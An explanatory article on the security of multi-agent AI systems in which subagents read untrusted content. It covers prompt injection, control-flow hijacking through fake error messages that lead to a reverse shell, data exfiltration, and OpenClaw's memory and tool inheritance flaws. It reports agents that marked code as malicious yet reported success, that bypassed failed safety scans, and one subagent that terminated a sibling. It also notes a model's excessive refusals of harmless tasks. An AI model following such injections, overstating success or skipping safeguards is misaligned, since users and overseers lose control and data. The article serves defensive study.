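# Security of delegated subagents that process untrusted content

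## How delegation works and where untrusted content enters

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents can also start another agent, called a *subagent*, to do one delegated task. The agent that starts the subagent and receives its result is the *parent agent*. Subagents often do the reading, and much of what they read is *untrusted content*: web pages, emails, files and tool results that someone other than the user or the operator (the company running the agent) may have written. This content can change what an agent does, and when several agents work together, it can also affect agents that did not read it.

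### Agents, harnesses and subagents

A language model on its own only produces text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a *harness*, software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. If the model outputs a request for a web search, for example, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then continues until it produces an answer instead of another tool request. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 engineering post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents as models "using tools in a loop".

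Everything the model processes at one time must fit in its *context window*, which is measured in tokens. The window starts with the *system prompt*, which contains the operator's instructions, followed by the user's messages, the model's output and the tool results. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes an example session with the coding agent Claude Code, in which file reads soon use more tokens than anything else. Of the 200,000 tokens available, the system prompt takes 4,200 and the user's first request 45, while a single source file takes 2,400.

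Developers use subagents mainly because a subagent usually has its own context window, which keeps the material it reads out of its parent's. In one example session, the parent agent sends a 120-token message asking about session timeouts, and the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. Subagents can also work in parallel, and developers can specialise them. In the Claude Code documentation, Anthropic lists benefits that include a system prompt for one domain, a restricted set of tools and a cheaper model.

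On Anthropic's internal research test in 2025, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, although multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Systems have since grown larger. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites the Chinese company Moonshot's own figures of up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system. When subagents start their own subagents, the topmost parent is the *main agent*, which many papers call the orchestrator. It decides when to start a subagent, which tools the subagent may call and how to combine the results.

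### A research task from request to report

Suppose an employee of a company uses an agent that can search the web and has access to the company's files and email. At the start of the session, the employee tells it never to email anyone outside the company. This is a *standing rule*, an instruction meant to hold for the whole session. An hour later, the employee asks which of five laboratory freezer suppliers offers the best warranty.

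The parent agent makes a plan and starts one subagent per supplier. It writes each subagent a *delegation message* describing its task. Anthropic's engineers learned that short messages work badly. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" and little else, one subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. These items improve the research, but they don't include the user's standing rules.

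Each subagent now runs its own loop. It searches, opens the supplier's warranty page and perhaps a forum thread and a PDF manual, and after each result it looks for gaps and refines the next query. When it has enough information, it writes a *report*, which the harness places in the parent agent's context. The parent has not seen the warranty page, the thread or the manual. It uses the five short reports it receives to write a recommendation or decide to send out more subagents.

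### Why text on a page can act as a command

Suppose one supplier's page contains a paragraph that no browser displays, telling AI systems to do something for the supplier. This is a *prompt injection*, meaning instructions placed in content so that a model follows them instead of its user's. Security writers distinguish direct injection, which a user types in, from indirect injection, which arrives through a web page, file or tool result. Subagents assigned to read such material face the indirect kind.

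The technique works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts the technique with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection. It receives the system prompt, the employee's question and the supplier's page as tokens, and predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

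Developers try to add the missing distinction between instructions and data by marking where outside text begins, training models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the data, and running detectors over incoming text. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but they do not create a boundary that software enforces. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but anyone who accepts it should design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

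How much an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on the agent's authority. A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The freezer supplier cannot open the company's mailbox, but the agent can, so if the supplier's text steers the agent, the supplier can use the agent's access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that, in the worst case, the attacker can use the agent's tools directly. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing.

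This rule is easy to state for a single agent, but delegation complicates it. The subagent that reads the supplier's page can satisfy the rule by running without email access. However, it then sends a report, whose content the supplier has influenced, to a parent agent that has email access.

### Where the research task can go wrong

The most obvious weak point is the content entering the subagent. If the subagent can only search and read, an injection can falsify its findings or perhaps leak information it holds through the web addresses it requests. The same injection can do far more if the subagent can also run commands or send email.

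A less visible failure happens earlier, at delegation. *Inheritance* is the passing of instructions, memory, tools or permissions from a parent agent to a subagent, and a subagent may inherit some of these without the others. A subagent with a fresh context starts without the earlier conversation, so it receives the rule against outside email only if the parent repeats it in the delegation message or someone has written it in a file that the harness also loads for subagents. If the harness passes down the email tool without the rule, the subagent can send outside email and has no instruction against it. Some products offer a *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's whole conversation. A fork receives the rule, but also any injected text already in that conversation.

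If the subagent reports back with a short summary, it may well leave out the injected paragraph, which helps protect the parent agent. But the summary also removes the evidence of where each statement came from, so the parent cannot easily separate the supplier's claims from the subagent's own assessment. An injection can also get the subagent to write a report that contains instructions for the parent. Researchers have hijacked multi-agent frameworks with such messages.

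Finally, when a long session fills the context window, many harnesses perform *compaction*, replacing the older conversation with a short summary. In Anthropic's example session, this shrinks the conversation to about 12% of its length. The summary keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, the files examined, errors and pending work, but drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Code glossary warns that instructions given only in conversation may not survive, whereas the harness rereads the main project instruction file from disk. The employee gave the email rule in conversation an hour ago, so it may be lost. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent protects its research plan from this kind of loss by saving it to memory before the context passes 200,000 tokens. A standing rule needs similar protection. Even while the rule is still in the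 window, it can lose influence over the model because so much text has come after it.

### How common injected text is on the live web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for injections that other people had put online, whereas most research on prompt injection uses attacks that the researchers wrote themselves. Their sample, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Software searched these for 3,963 typical phrases and found 27,860 matches. Reviewers discarded matches that only discussed or quoted injections, which left 12,075 real ones on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

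That comes to roughly eight pages in a million. The team also looked for pages likely to contain injections using Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Because of how these pages were chosen, the larger collection can be used to study what injections look like, but not to estimate how common they are.

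Most injections in the collection try to disrupt automated readers or protect content from them. The 8,894 in the first group typically try to make the reader output random numbers or nonsense, while the 4,093 in the second try to protect personal data or copyrighted text. A third group of 3,096 tries to expose bots, and one injection can fall into several groups. Only 1,521 promote a product, a source or a person, as the freezer supplier's did, and 13 try to extract secrets. In the Common Crawl sample, the site's own operator had placed about 81% of the injections, while comments and other user contributions accounted for under 2%. About 87% of the full collection is invisible to human visitors, and much of it sits in page headers or metadata that browsers never display. Of the affected pages with a year-old archive copy, 66% already contained an injection then.

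Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarise the pages, which were supplied in four formats. With plain text, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs overall, and small models did so in 8%. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% with formats that preserve the page's markup. This is probably because the markup reveals that the text was hidden, but also because long pages overflowed some models' context windows, which left them unable to produce a usable summary. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

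These figures are only partly reassuring. The count is a lower bound because the search covered known phrasings and missed disguised text, most other languages, images, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. The summarising models had no tools, so the test doesn't show whether an injection could make an agent send emails or delete files. An attacker targeting a particular company also needs just one page that its agents are likely to open, so the average over the whole web is a poor guide to that company's risk. Google's security team has scanned Common Crawl as well, and also found many false matches from research papers and security blogs. SecurityWeek reported that the genuine finds were pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance, with some malicious attacks among them. Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose 32%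 between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Limits outside the model

If some injections will get through, the damage depends on what the surrounding software permits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, lists delegation hierarchies among the design choices that can contain or amplify an agent's vulnerabilities. It warns that injected text can enter an agent's memory, spread to other agents and resurface in later decisions. The brief draws on discussions with security experts and presents no original measurements, so it supports the concern but doesn't show how often injected text spreads this way.

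Every action passes through the harness, so it is a natural place for controls. A *hook* is a script that the harness runs at a fixed event, such as before every tool call, and it can block the action. A hook that rejects outside email addresses would enforce the employee's rule even after compaction had erased it from the conversation. A *permission mode* is a setting that decides which actions run without asking the user. Asking has limits, since agents working in parallel generate more output than anyone can review piece by piece, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that prompts users click through create only an "illusion of oversight".

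*Least privilege* is the principle that a component gets only the access its task needs. A subagent comparing warranties needs a search tool and a page reader, but not the mailbox. The Forum's brief connects this principle to what Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. One proposal is that no agent should have all three. In the freezer example, the subagent meets this rule because it has only the untrusted content and a way to send web requests. The parent agent has the private data and the email account, so it meets the rule only if its designers treat the subagent's report as trusted text.

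## Reports that redirect the parent agent: the control-flow hijacking experiments

In the freezer example, the parent agent holds the email account and reads its subagents' reports as trusted text. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested how an attacker could exploit that trust. They put hostile content where one agent would read it and counted how often the system then ran the attacker's code. With a malicious web page, this happened in about half to three-quarters of runs, depending on the system.

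### How a report changes the next step

Control flow in a multi-agent system is the order in which the agents act and the task each one gets. In many systems, the main agent chooses the next subagent based on the reports so far. Triedman and colleagues divide the information in those reports into data, which is the content itself (such as the text of a file), and metadata, which steers the work (such as error messages and progress updates). Both reach the model as text, so a stranger who writes the data can also imitate metadata.

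*Control-flow hijacking* exploits this by using content that one agent reads to change which agent the system calls next and what task that agent gets. Triedman and colleagues model a run as a list of actions, each of which depends on the output of earlier ones. They define an attack as a document that, once an agent has processed it, replaces the rest of the list with actions the attacker chose.

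The simplest case starts with a user who wants to see what is in a file, perhaps a saved email attachment. The main agent delegates this to a file-reading subagent. The file contains text that imitates a technical error and offers a false remedy that involves running code. The subagent accurately reports what it found. The main agent takes the report as a trusted subagent's description of an obstacle, so it tells a third agent, which runs code, to apply the remedy.

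The subagent becomes a confused deputy just by reading and reporting. The attacker's request enters the system in untrusted content and reaches the main agent as the output of a trusted component. Triedman and colleagues compare this to laundering.

### Frameworks, models and success rates

The team attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using near-default settings. They tested three of AutoGen's methods for coordinating agents. In Magentic-One, a main agent picks the next subagent and keeps a ledger of tasks. Selector works similarly but without the ledger, and in Round-Robin the agents take turns in a preset order. The models, all in use in early 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. CrewAI was tested only with the OpenAI models because the Gemini models did not work with it.

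The hostile content took four main forms: a text file on the user's machine, a web page that led the system to download a second file, a web page that contained the whole attack, and a web page with only a screenshot of the attack text. The team wrote three versions of the false error and two wordings of the user's innocent request, and ran each combination ten times. A typical success rate for one model is therefore based on 60 runs. In most tests the attacker's code was a reverse shell, a script that gives the attacker remote control of the computer's command line. The team altered the code-running agent to write a marker to a file instead of running the script.

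The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, averaged over the models. For comparison, the last two columns show results for injection texts from earlier research and for a user who openly asks for the malicious action.

| System | Local file | Web page with download | Single web page | Screenshot | Earlier injection texts | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 67% | 22% | 30% | 0% | 26% |
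| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 70% | 22% | 27% | not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 77% | 19% | 36% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 58% | 53% | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 2% | 49% | not tested | not tested | 0% | 50% |

The first four columns are averages of the paper's model-by-model results. The paper's summary gives a lower range for web pages, 45% to 64%, apparently because it switches AutoGen's web-page average with its local-file average.

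The success rates behind these averages vary widely between models. In MetaGPT, the attack using a web page with a download succeeded in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoGen's Round-Robin system ran the attacker's code every time. The preset turn order evidently gave no protection, presumably because the code-running agent gets its turn whatever the others report, and the attack only has to influence what that agent does on its turn.

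Many developers run agents in a container to isolate malicious code from the rest of the computer, but the user's data may be inside the container too. On CrewAI, the team also tried to steal personal information that the system held. With GPT-4o in every role, this worked in 37% of runs when the attack came from a local file and 27% when it came from a web page, compared with 68% and 62% for the reverse shell. The team thinks the rates were lower because theft takes more steps.

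### Why safe agents made an unsafe system

When a user openly asked for the malicious action, GPT-4o refused in 72% of runs and never carried it out. When the attack came through the downloading web page, systems running on GPT-4o executed the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of runs. The Gemini models never refused the user's open request and carried it out about 40% of the time, so the evidence that hijacking gets past refusals comes from the OpenAI models.

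The comparison with plain prompt injection is weaker. Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking is a different kind of attack, since three injection texts from earlier research almost never made the systems run malicious code. But three known texts can't show that an agent resists injection in general, and a false error message with a remedy is itself an instruction placed in content. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), in which the security firm Trail of Bits reproduces the attack on Google's agent development kit, describes it as a variant of prompt injection, which seems the better label. The attack is new in that it targets the coordination between agents, and it can succeed even if the agent that reads the text does nothing wrong.

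An agent can refuse only what it recognises as harmful, and in these systems the harmful action was split across several agents. The file reader only had to read a file, the main agent encountered what appeared to be a technical obstacle, and the code-running agent received an instruction from its parent.

The systems also kept trying after a refusal. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself and labelled it dangerous, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the script as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but told the main agent that it had succeeded. The main agent then ordered it to run the code. (Parent agents can also overlook harm that a subagent has already done.)

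Users usually want agents to work around obstacles, but doing so can be unsafe even when the obstacle is real. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used no hostile text. They made protective steps fail, such as the scan that should come before a file upload, and observed how agents changed their plans. The agent went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the failures were random. Across both conditions, it still completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so the user would have seen a success.

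### When a paraphrase hides the attack

A parent agent that is good at spotting injections may never see the original text. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system with a main agent, a database agent and an agent that sends emails. The database agent could read private records only when the user had permission. The attacker, who had no permission, planted an injection in a public table and waited for a user with permission to ask an ordinary question. An attack counted as successful only if employees' social security numbers reached the attacker's email address.

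The team ran 3,000 trials on each of five models from around mid-2025. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the database and how much the attacker knew about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once in every 9 to 20 queries, and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. o4-mini leaked them once in total, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Naik and colleagues then combined the two models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the main agent and GPT-4.1-mini in the subagents, one attack succeeded per 6 to 16 queries. The database agent had paraphrased the injected instruction in a way that obscured its purpose, so the main agent saw nothing suspicious. With the roles reversed, all attacks failed in four of six configurations and needed at least 84 queries in the other two. Anthropic lists using a cheaper model for subagents as one advantage of delegation, but here it removed most of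 the protection the stronger model had provided.

### Results on newer models

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in October 2026. The experiment divided the tools in AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections, among two to four subagents under a main agent. Each model faced 949 attacks. Without added defences, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

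This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks when there was no injection, so some of its resistance may be excess caution. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result of zero as general immunity, because attackers can adapt their texts to a particular system, and participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. The benchmark also differs from the 2025 experiments, so it can't show how well the original attack would work today.

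The experiments also showed that agents that are secure individually can form an insecure system. In one demonstration, every agent ran under CaMeL, a defence in which an agent plans its actions before it reads untrusted content. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained an injection. The injection did not change the plans of the main agent or the database agent. But the main agent put the summary into its delegation message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and added a step to email the applicants' data to the attacker.

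Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Suppose a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted content, and a parent agent can write the result of one call into its next delegation message. Then some user requests will let the untrusted content influence another agent's plan, even if each agent is secure by itself. Attacks of this kind rarely succeeded on the benchmark (0.5% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), but every attack that got past CaMeL used this weakness.

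### Checking each step against the task

One defence is to have a second model check whether each step serves the user's request. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* audits an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has moved away from its goal, though Meta described such checks as still experimental when it introduced them. Task Shield blocks tool calls that don't contribute to the user's task. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 follow-up by Jha and colleagues, found such checks insufficient.

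The false error message makes running the file look like progress on the task, because the user wants to see the file and it reportedly won't open until someone runs it. A checker that tests only whether the step is relevant and helpful will probably approve it. To reject the step, the checker would have to detect that the report is false, and it may have no more information than the main agent had.

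Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, measured whether injections succeed more often when they stay close to the user's task. If a user asks for a workshop announcement, for example, an injection can demand something unrelated or ask for the same announcement with the wrong starting time. On language tasks, with three attempts allowed per task, injections designed to produce a wrong but relevant answer succeeded more often than unrelated ones on all seven models, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate was 3.2% for unrelated injections and 36.7% for relevant ones. These tests didn't involve separate checkers or subagents, so they are indirect evidence, but they suggest that relevance to the task is a poor test of safety.

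### Permitting only a planned sequence of calls

The follow-up proposes to prevent hijacking by restricting the sequence of agent calls. Before any agent reads untrusted content, the system determines which calls the task needs and in what order. The harness then rejects any other call. For a request to show a file, the permitted sequence might be one call to the file-reading agent followed by an answer to the user. Even if a report convincingly recommends running code, the harness rejects the call because the sequence doesn't include the code-running agent. Ordinary software can make this check without judging whether the report is true.

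*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method in detail for a single agent and its tools. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that would fulfil it, with a checklist of permitted arguments for each call. The checklist matters because an attacker may be able to misuse a call that the plan allows. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, the sequence permits a booking, and only the checklist stops an injection from changing the route. When a multi-agent system calls agents instead of tools, the delegation message needs a similar check, since an approved agent can still receive a harmful task.

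A strict plan also blocks legitimate work, because agents often learn what to do next from what they read. Li and colleagues therefore allow unplanned calls that only read information. For unplanned calls that change data or affect the outside world, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intention, and if it doesn't, the system asks the user. This brings back the kind of judgement that hijacking exploits, but only for unplanned calls. On AgentDojo, the full defence, which also removes suspected injections from tool results, cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 1.4%.

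Other designs also keep the plan away from untrusted text. *MetaPI* describes a version of DRIFT that denies every call if the planner fails, so a planning error can't leave the agent unrestricted. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) builds a graph of permitted actions from the user's request, then compares it with the agent's actions, including the source of each call's arguments. Trail of Bits recommends attaching a record of sources to every message and checking the chain of commands in software before anything runs.

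A permitted sequence of calls doesn't protect the content of a report. An injection on a freezer supplier's page could still make a subagent overstate the warranty, and the parent agent would recommend the wrong freezer without making a forbidden call. The method also offers less protection when the task involves running code, because the plan then has to include the code-running agent.

### Fourteen attack types against six agents

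Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared many routes into a single six-agent system that analyses financial documents. A main agent coordinates the other five, which retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse results, check regulatory compliance and write the output. The study covers 14 attack types with 50 attack texts each. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

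Paul and Nandy combined four defences. The first adds a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to each message between agents. The second filters everything that enters or leaves an agent, with a classifier that detects instructions and with limits on format and length. The third applies least privilege to each agent's tools, and the fourth monitors messages for unexpected recipients or volumes. The table shows the success rates with system prompt instructions as the only protection, with the most effective single defence, and with all four.

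| Where the attack enters | Attack types | System prompt only | Best single defence | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 8.4% (filtering) | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 4 | 43% | 9.5% (filtering) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% (signatures) | 1.2% |
| Main agent's coordination | 3 | 28% | 4.5% (monitoring) | 3.4% |

Attacks succeeded most often through documents and other tool results, and poisoned documents had the highest success rate of any single type, at 48%. Restricting tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. When it was the only defense, though, attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time, because an agent can misuse the tools its role allows.

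Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old by 2026, and reported the highest rate among the three for each attack type. The absolute rates therefore overstate the risk for at least some of these models and are weak evidence about current ones. The headline result, an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%, also doesn't fully match the category rates. They are consistent with the first number, but with all four defences they average about 3.2%. The paper appeared at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference.

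A more serious limit is that the attack texts were fixed. The team revised texts that failed against the system prompts during preparation, but the study does not report similar revisions against the four defences. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

The signatures also seem to have a larger effect in the results than their design can explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. In the 2025 hijacking experiments, the hostile report did come from the file-reading agent, so it would have carried a valid signature. The record of origin could help if it showed that an untrusted file had influenced the report, but the receiving agent would then need a rule for what such a report may make it do.

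## What passes from parent to child: the OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero study

In the hijacking experiments, hostile text moved upward, from a subagent's report to its parent agent. It can also move downward, because a parent agent that has read an injection may pass it to every subagent it starts. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) assume that an attacker already controls one agent and study how far the harm spreads. They ran their attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent that users talk to through chat apps, and compared its design with those of two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero.

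The study describes four weaknesses: subagents receive too much of their parent's memory, they get tools they don't need, they keep working from outdated copies, and they can end each other's work. It demonstrates each weakness but reports no success rates, so it shows that these failures can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

### A tree of agents and three rules

The study models a multi-agent system as a tree. The main agent is the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, such as planning or retrieval, and a set of capabilities, such as starting a subagent, ending one or talking to the user. The role determines which tools a subagent should have.

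Each subagent also has a memory mode, which determines whether it inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none. Memory here includes the current conversation, retrieved material and notes the agent has saved to disk.

Subagents are either task-oriented or session-based. Task-oriented subagents, like the freezer researchers, each do one job and report back. A session-based subagent holds a continuing conversation, often in its own chat thread, where the user can write to it directly.

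Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, meaning conditions that a secure system must never violate:

- **Termination:** an agent may end another agent only if it has the capability to end agents and is either the target's direct parent or the main agent.
- **Memory isolation:** a subagent's memory contains no more of its parent's memory than its mode allows.
- **Resource access:** a subagent can use only the tools that its role calls for.

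In symbols, let $a_0$ be the main agent, $E$ the set of parent-child pairs, $\kappa(a)$ the capabilities of agent $a$, and $m(a)$ its memory. Let $\rho(b)$ be the role of subagent $b$ and $\tau(\rho(b))$ the tools authorised for that role. The termination rule is

$$\text{Terminate}(a,b) \Rightarrow \text{kill} \in \kappa(a) \land \big((a,b) \in E \lor a = a_0\big)$$

For a subagent $b$ with parent $a$, the memory rule is

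$$m(b) \subseteq \begin{cases} m(a) & \text{with full inheritance} \\ \sigma(a,b) & \text{with partial inheritance} \\ \emptyset & \text{with no inheritance} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma(a,b)$ is the part of its memory that the parent selects. The resource rule is

$$\text{Access}(b) \subseteq \tau(\rho(b))$$

The memory rule is weaker than it looks because it compares what a subagent receives with the mode someone chose, whereas the resource rule compares the subagent's tools with what its role needs. A system that openly copies everything into every subagent satisfies the memory rule and still spreads every injection. OpenClaw now documents full copying as the default for some subagents.

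### How one injection reaches every descendant

Suppose the main agent in the freezer example, $a_0$, itself opens a supplier's email containing an injection $\epsilon$. The main agent then starts a subagent $a_1$ to compare warranties, and $a_1$ starts a subagent $a_2$ to extract figures from PDF manuals.

With full copying, $m(a_1) = m(a_0)$ when $a_1$ starts, so $a_1$ has the injection. When $a_2$ starts, $m(a_2) = m(a_1)$, so $a_2$ has it too, although $a_2$ never opened the email and nobody deliberately sent it the text. The same copying happens in each later generation, so a single injection in the main agent's memory reaches every descendant that starts afterwards. Whether each descendant obeys it depends on the model.

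Now suppose $a_0$ gives $a_1$ only the five manuals and a question about warranty length. The email is left out, so $\epsilon \notin m(a_1)$, and $a_1$ cannot pass on its text. Cai and colleagues call this a "partial natural barrier". It is partial because the parent writes the delegation message after reading the email. If the injection has already steered the parent, the parent can restate the attacker's request in that message, much as applicants' data and an injected instruction reached the notification agent in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* A rule about which parts of the parent's memory get copied doesn't cover new text that the parent writes.

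Copying also happens only from parent to child. If $a_2$ had opened the email, the two agents above it would have received only its report. This is a reason to give untrusted content to subagents that have no subagents of their own, although their reports then need the protections discussed earlier.

To test inheritance on OpenClaw, the researchers gave the main agent a rule to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a message contained a certain keyword. They then had it start a session-based subagent to tell jokes about history, without mentioning the file. When they sent the subagent a message containing the keyword, it read the file and reported its contents.

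The rule was a harmless stand-in for an injection, and the researchers had given it openly. The test shows that a rule can reach a subagent with an unrelated job, but not how it gets there. In OpenClaw, the model decides whether to leave information in the conversation or save it to disk. The joke teller could have received the rule in a copy of the conversation, in a shared file or in its delegation message. Cai and colleagues attribute the transfer to copying of the full conversation, but an older version of OpenClaw's documentation describes subagents as isolated by default, with only two instruction files loaded into their context. The route matters for any fix because isolating the conversation would not block a rule stored in a shared file.

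The researchers also describe the inheritance as "live", because the joke teller reported new contents after they changed the file. But an old copy of the rule would have produced the same result, since the subagent opened the file only when the keyword arrived.

### Tools beyond the role

By default, OpenClaw gave subagents every tool except those for listing, reading, messaging and starting other sessions. Subagents could access files, browse the web, use installed plugins and, where the operator had enabled it, use the command line. They could also fall back on the main agent's credentials. A subagent that only had to read warranty pages could therefore run commands, if enabled, and use the main agent's accounts, which makes an inherited injection much more dangerous.

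In the test, the researchers put a malicious program disguised as an audio file on the machine. They started a subagent with a prompt unrelated to running programs, then told it to run the file and make it start at every login. The subagent did both, and OpenClaw never blocked a step or asked for confirmation. After a restart, the program ran automatically.

This is good evidence that OpenClaw did not limit tools by role, but weaker evidence of what a stranger could achieve. The researchers gave the subagent its instructions directly and had turned on command-line access, their one stated change to a largely default configuration. They also chose the disguise to get around the model vendor's safeguards, so the model evidently still made a more obvious attack harder.

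### Copies that outlive a correction

A subagent $b$ that inherits memory gets a snapshot of its parent $a$'s memory from the time $t_0$ when the subagent started, so $m(b) = m(a)|_{t_0}$. The parent's memory at a later time $t$ is $m(a)|_t$, and changes made after $t_0$ don't reach the subagent. Suppose the main agent starts a fork at 10:00, and at 10:05 someone finds an injection in the conversation and deletes it from the main agent's memory. The fork still has the injection and may act on it. If the employee adds the rule against outside email at 10:05, the fork doesn't receive that either.

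Briefing the subagent narrowly reduces what the snapshot contains, but the snapshot still goes out of date. A task-oriented subagent that received only five manuals will keep comparing all five after the user has dropped two of the suppliers. The parent's information can also be out of date, because the subagent's findings stay in its own context until it reports.

In a slightly different test, the main agent checked a status file and recorded that the resource was safe, while a subagent changed the same file to say that the resource was compromised. Both writes succeeded. The record still listed the resource as safe, and OpenClaw notified neither agent of what the other had done.

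This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, which can happen whenever two programs share a file without coordinating. A compromised subagent could exploit it to get a bad file past a check, especially if the file is large and nobody wants to check it again. But the test doesn't involve inherited memory. The more worrying case is an injection that keeps acting in a subagent after it has been removed from the parent. Cai and colleagues argue that this follows from the way snapshots work, which seems right, but they don't demonstrate it.

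### One subagent ending another's work

In the last test, the main agent started two subagents to track the price of bitcoin. A session-based subagent was to report the price every 30 minutes, and a task-oriented one was to update it every ten seconds for an hour. The researchers told the session-based subagent to terminate the task-oriented one, and it did. This violated the termination rule because the two were siblings. A hijacked subagent could use the same ability to terminate a sibling that monitors or verifies its work.

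OpenClaw's developers already knew of a closely related flaw. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how a leaf subagent (one that cannot start subagents of its own) could end or redirect its siblings. OpenClaw had checked such requests against the parent's authority instead of the subagent's own. Redirecting was arguably worse, because the sibling would carry out the new instructions with its own, broader tools. The entry rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists version 2026.3.11 as the fix.

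The study tested "Version 3.13", which is probably 2026.3.13 and so came after the fix. If so, the subagent ended its sibling despite the fix. Cai and colleagues write that it did this "through its own reasoning process" and name no tool, but it must have acted through something the harness offered. It may have used the command line, or the fix may not have covered session-based subagents. If it used the command line, then a check on the official control tool is not enough for any subagent that can also run commands.

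### Five more models and two simpler frameworks

The team repeated the attacks with models from five more vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the core behaviour. Cai and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are in the framework and that changing the model "provides no meaningful security improvement".

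The first half of that conclusion is sound, because whether an injection reaches a subagent, and which tools the subagent has at that point, depends on the harness. The second half goes too far. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that whether the subagent obeys the injection depends heavily on the model, and a study without success rates cannot detect such differences.

For Hermes and Agent Zero, Cai and colleagues compare the designs and describe no attack runs. The table gives their findings.

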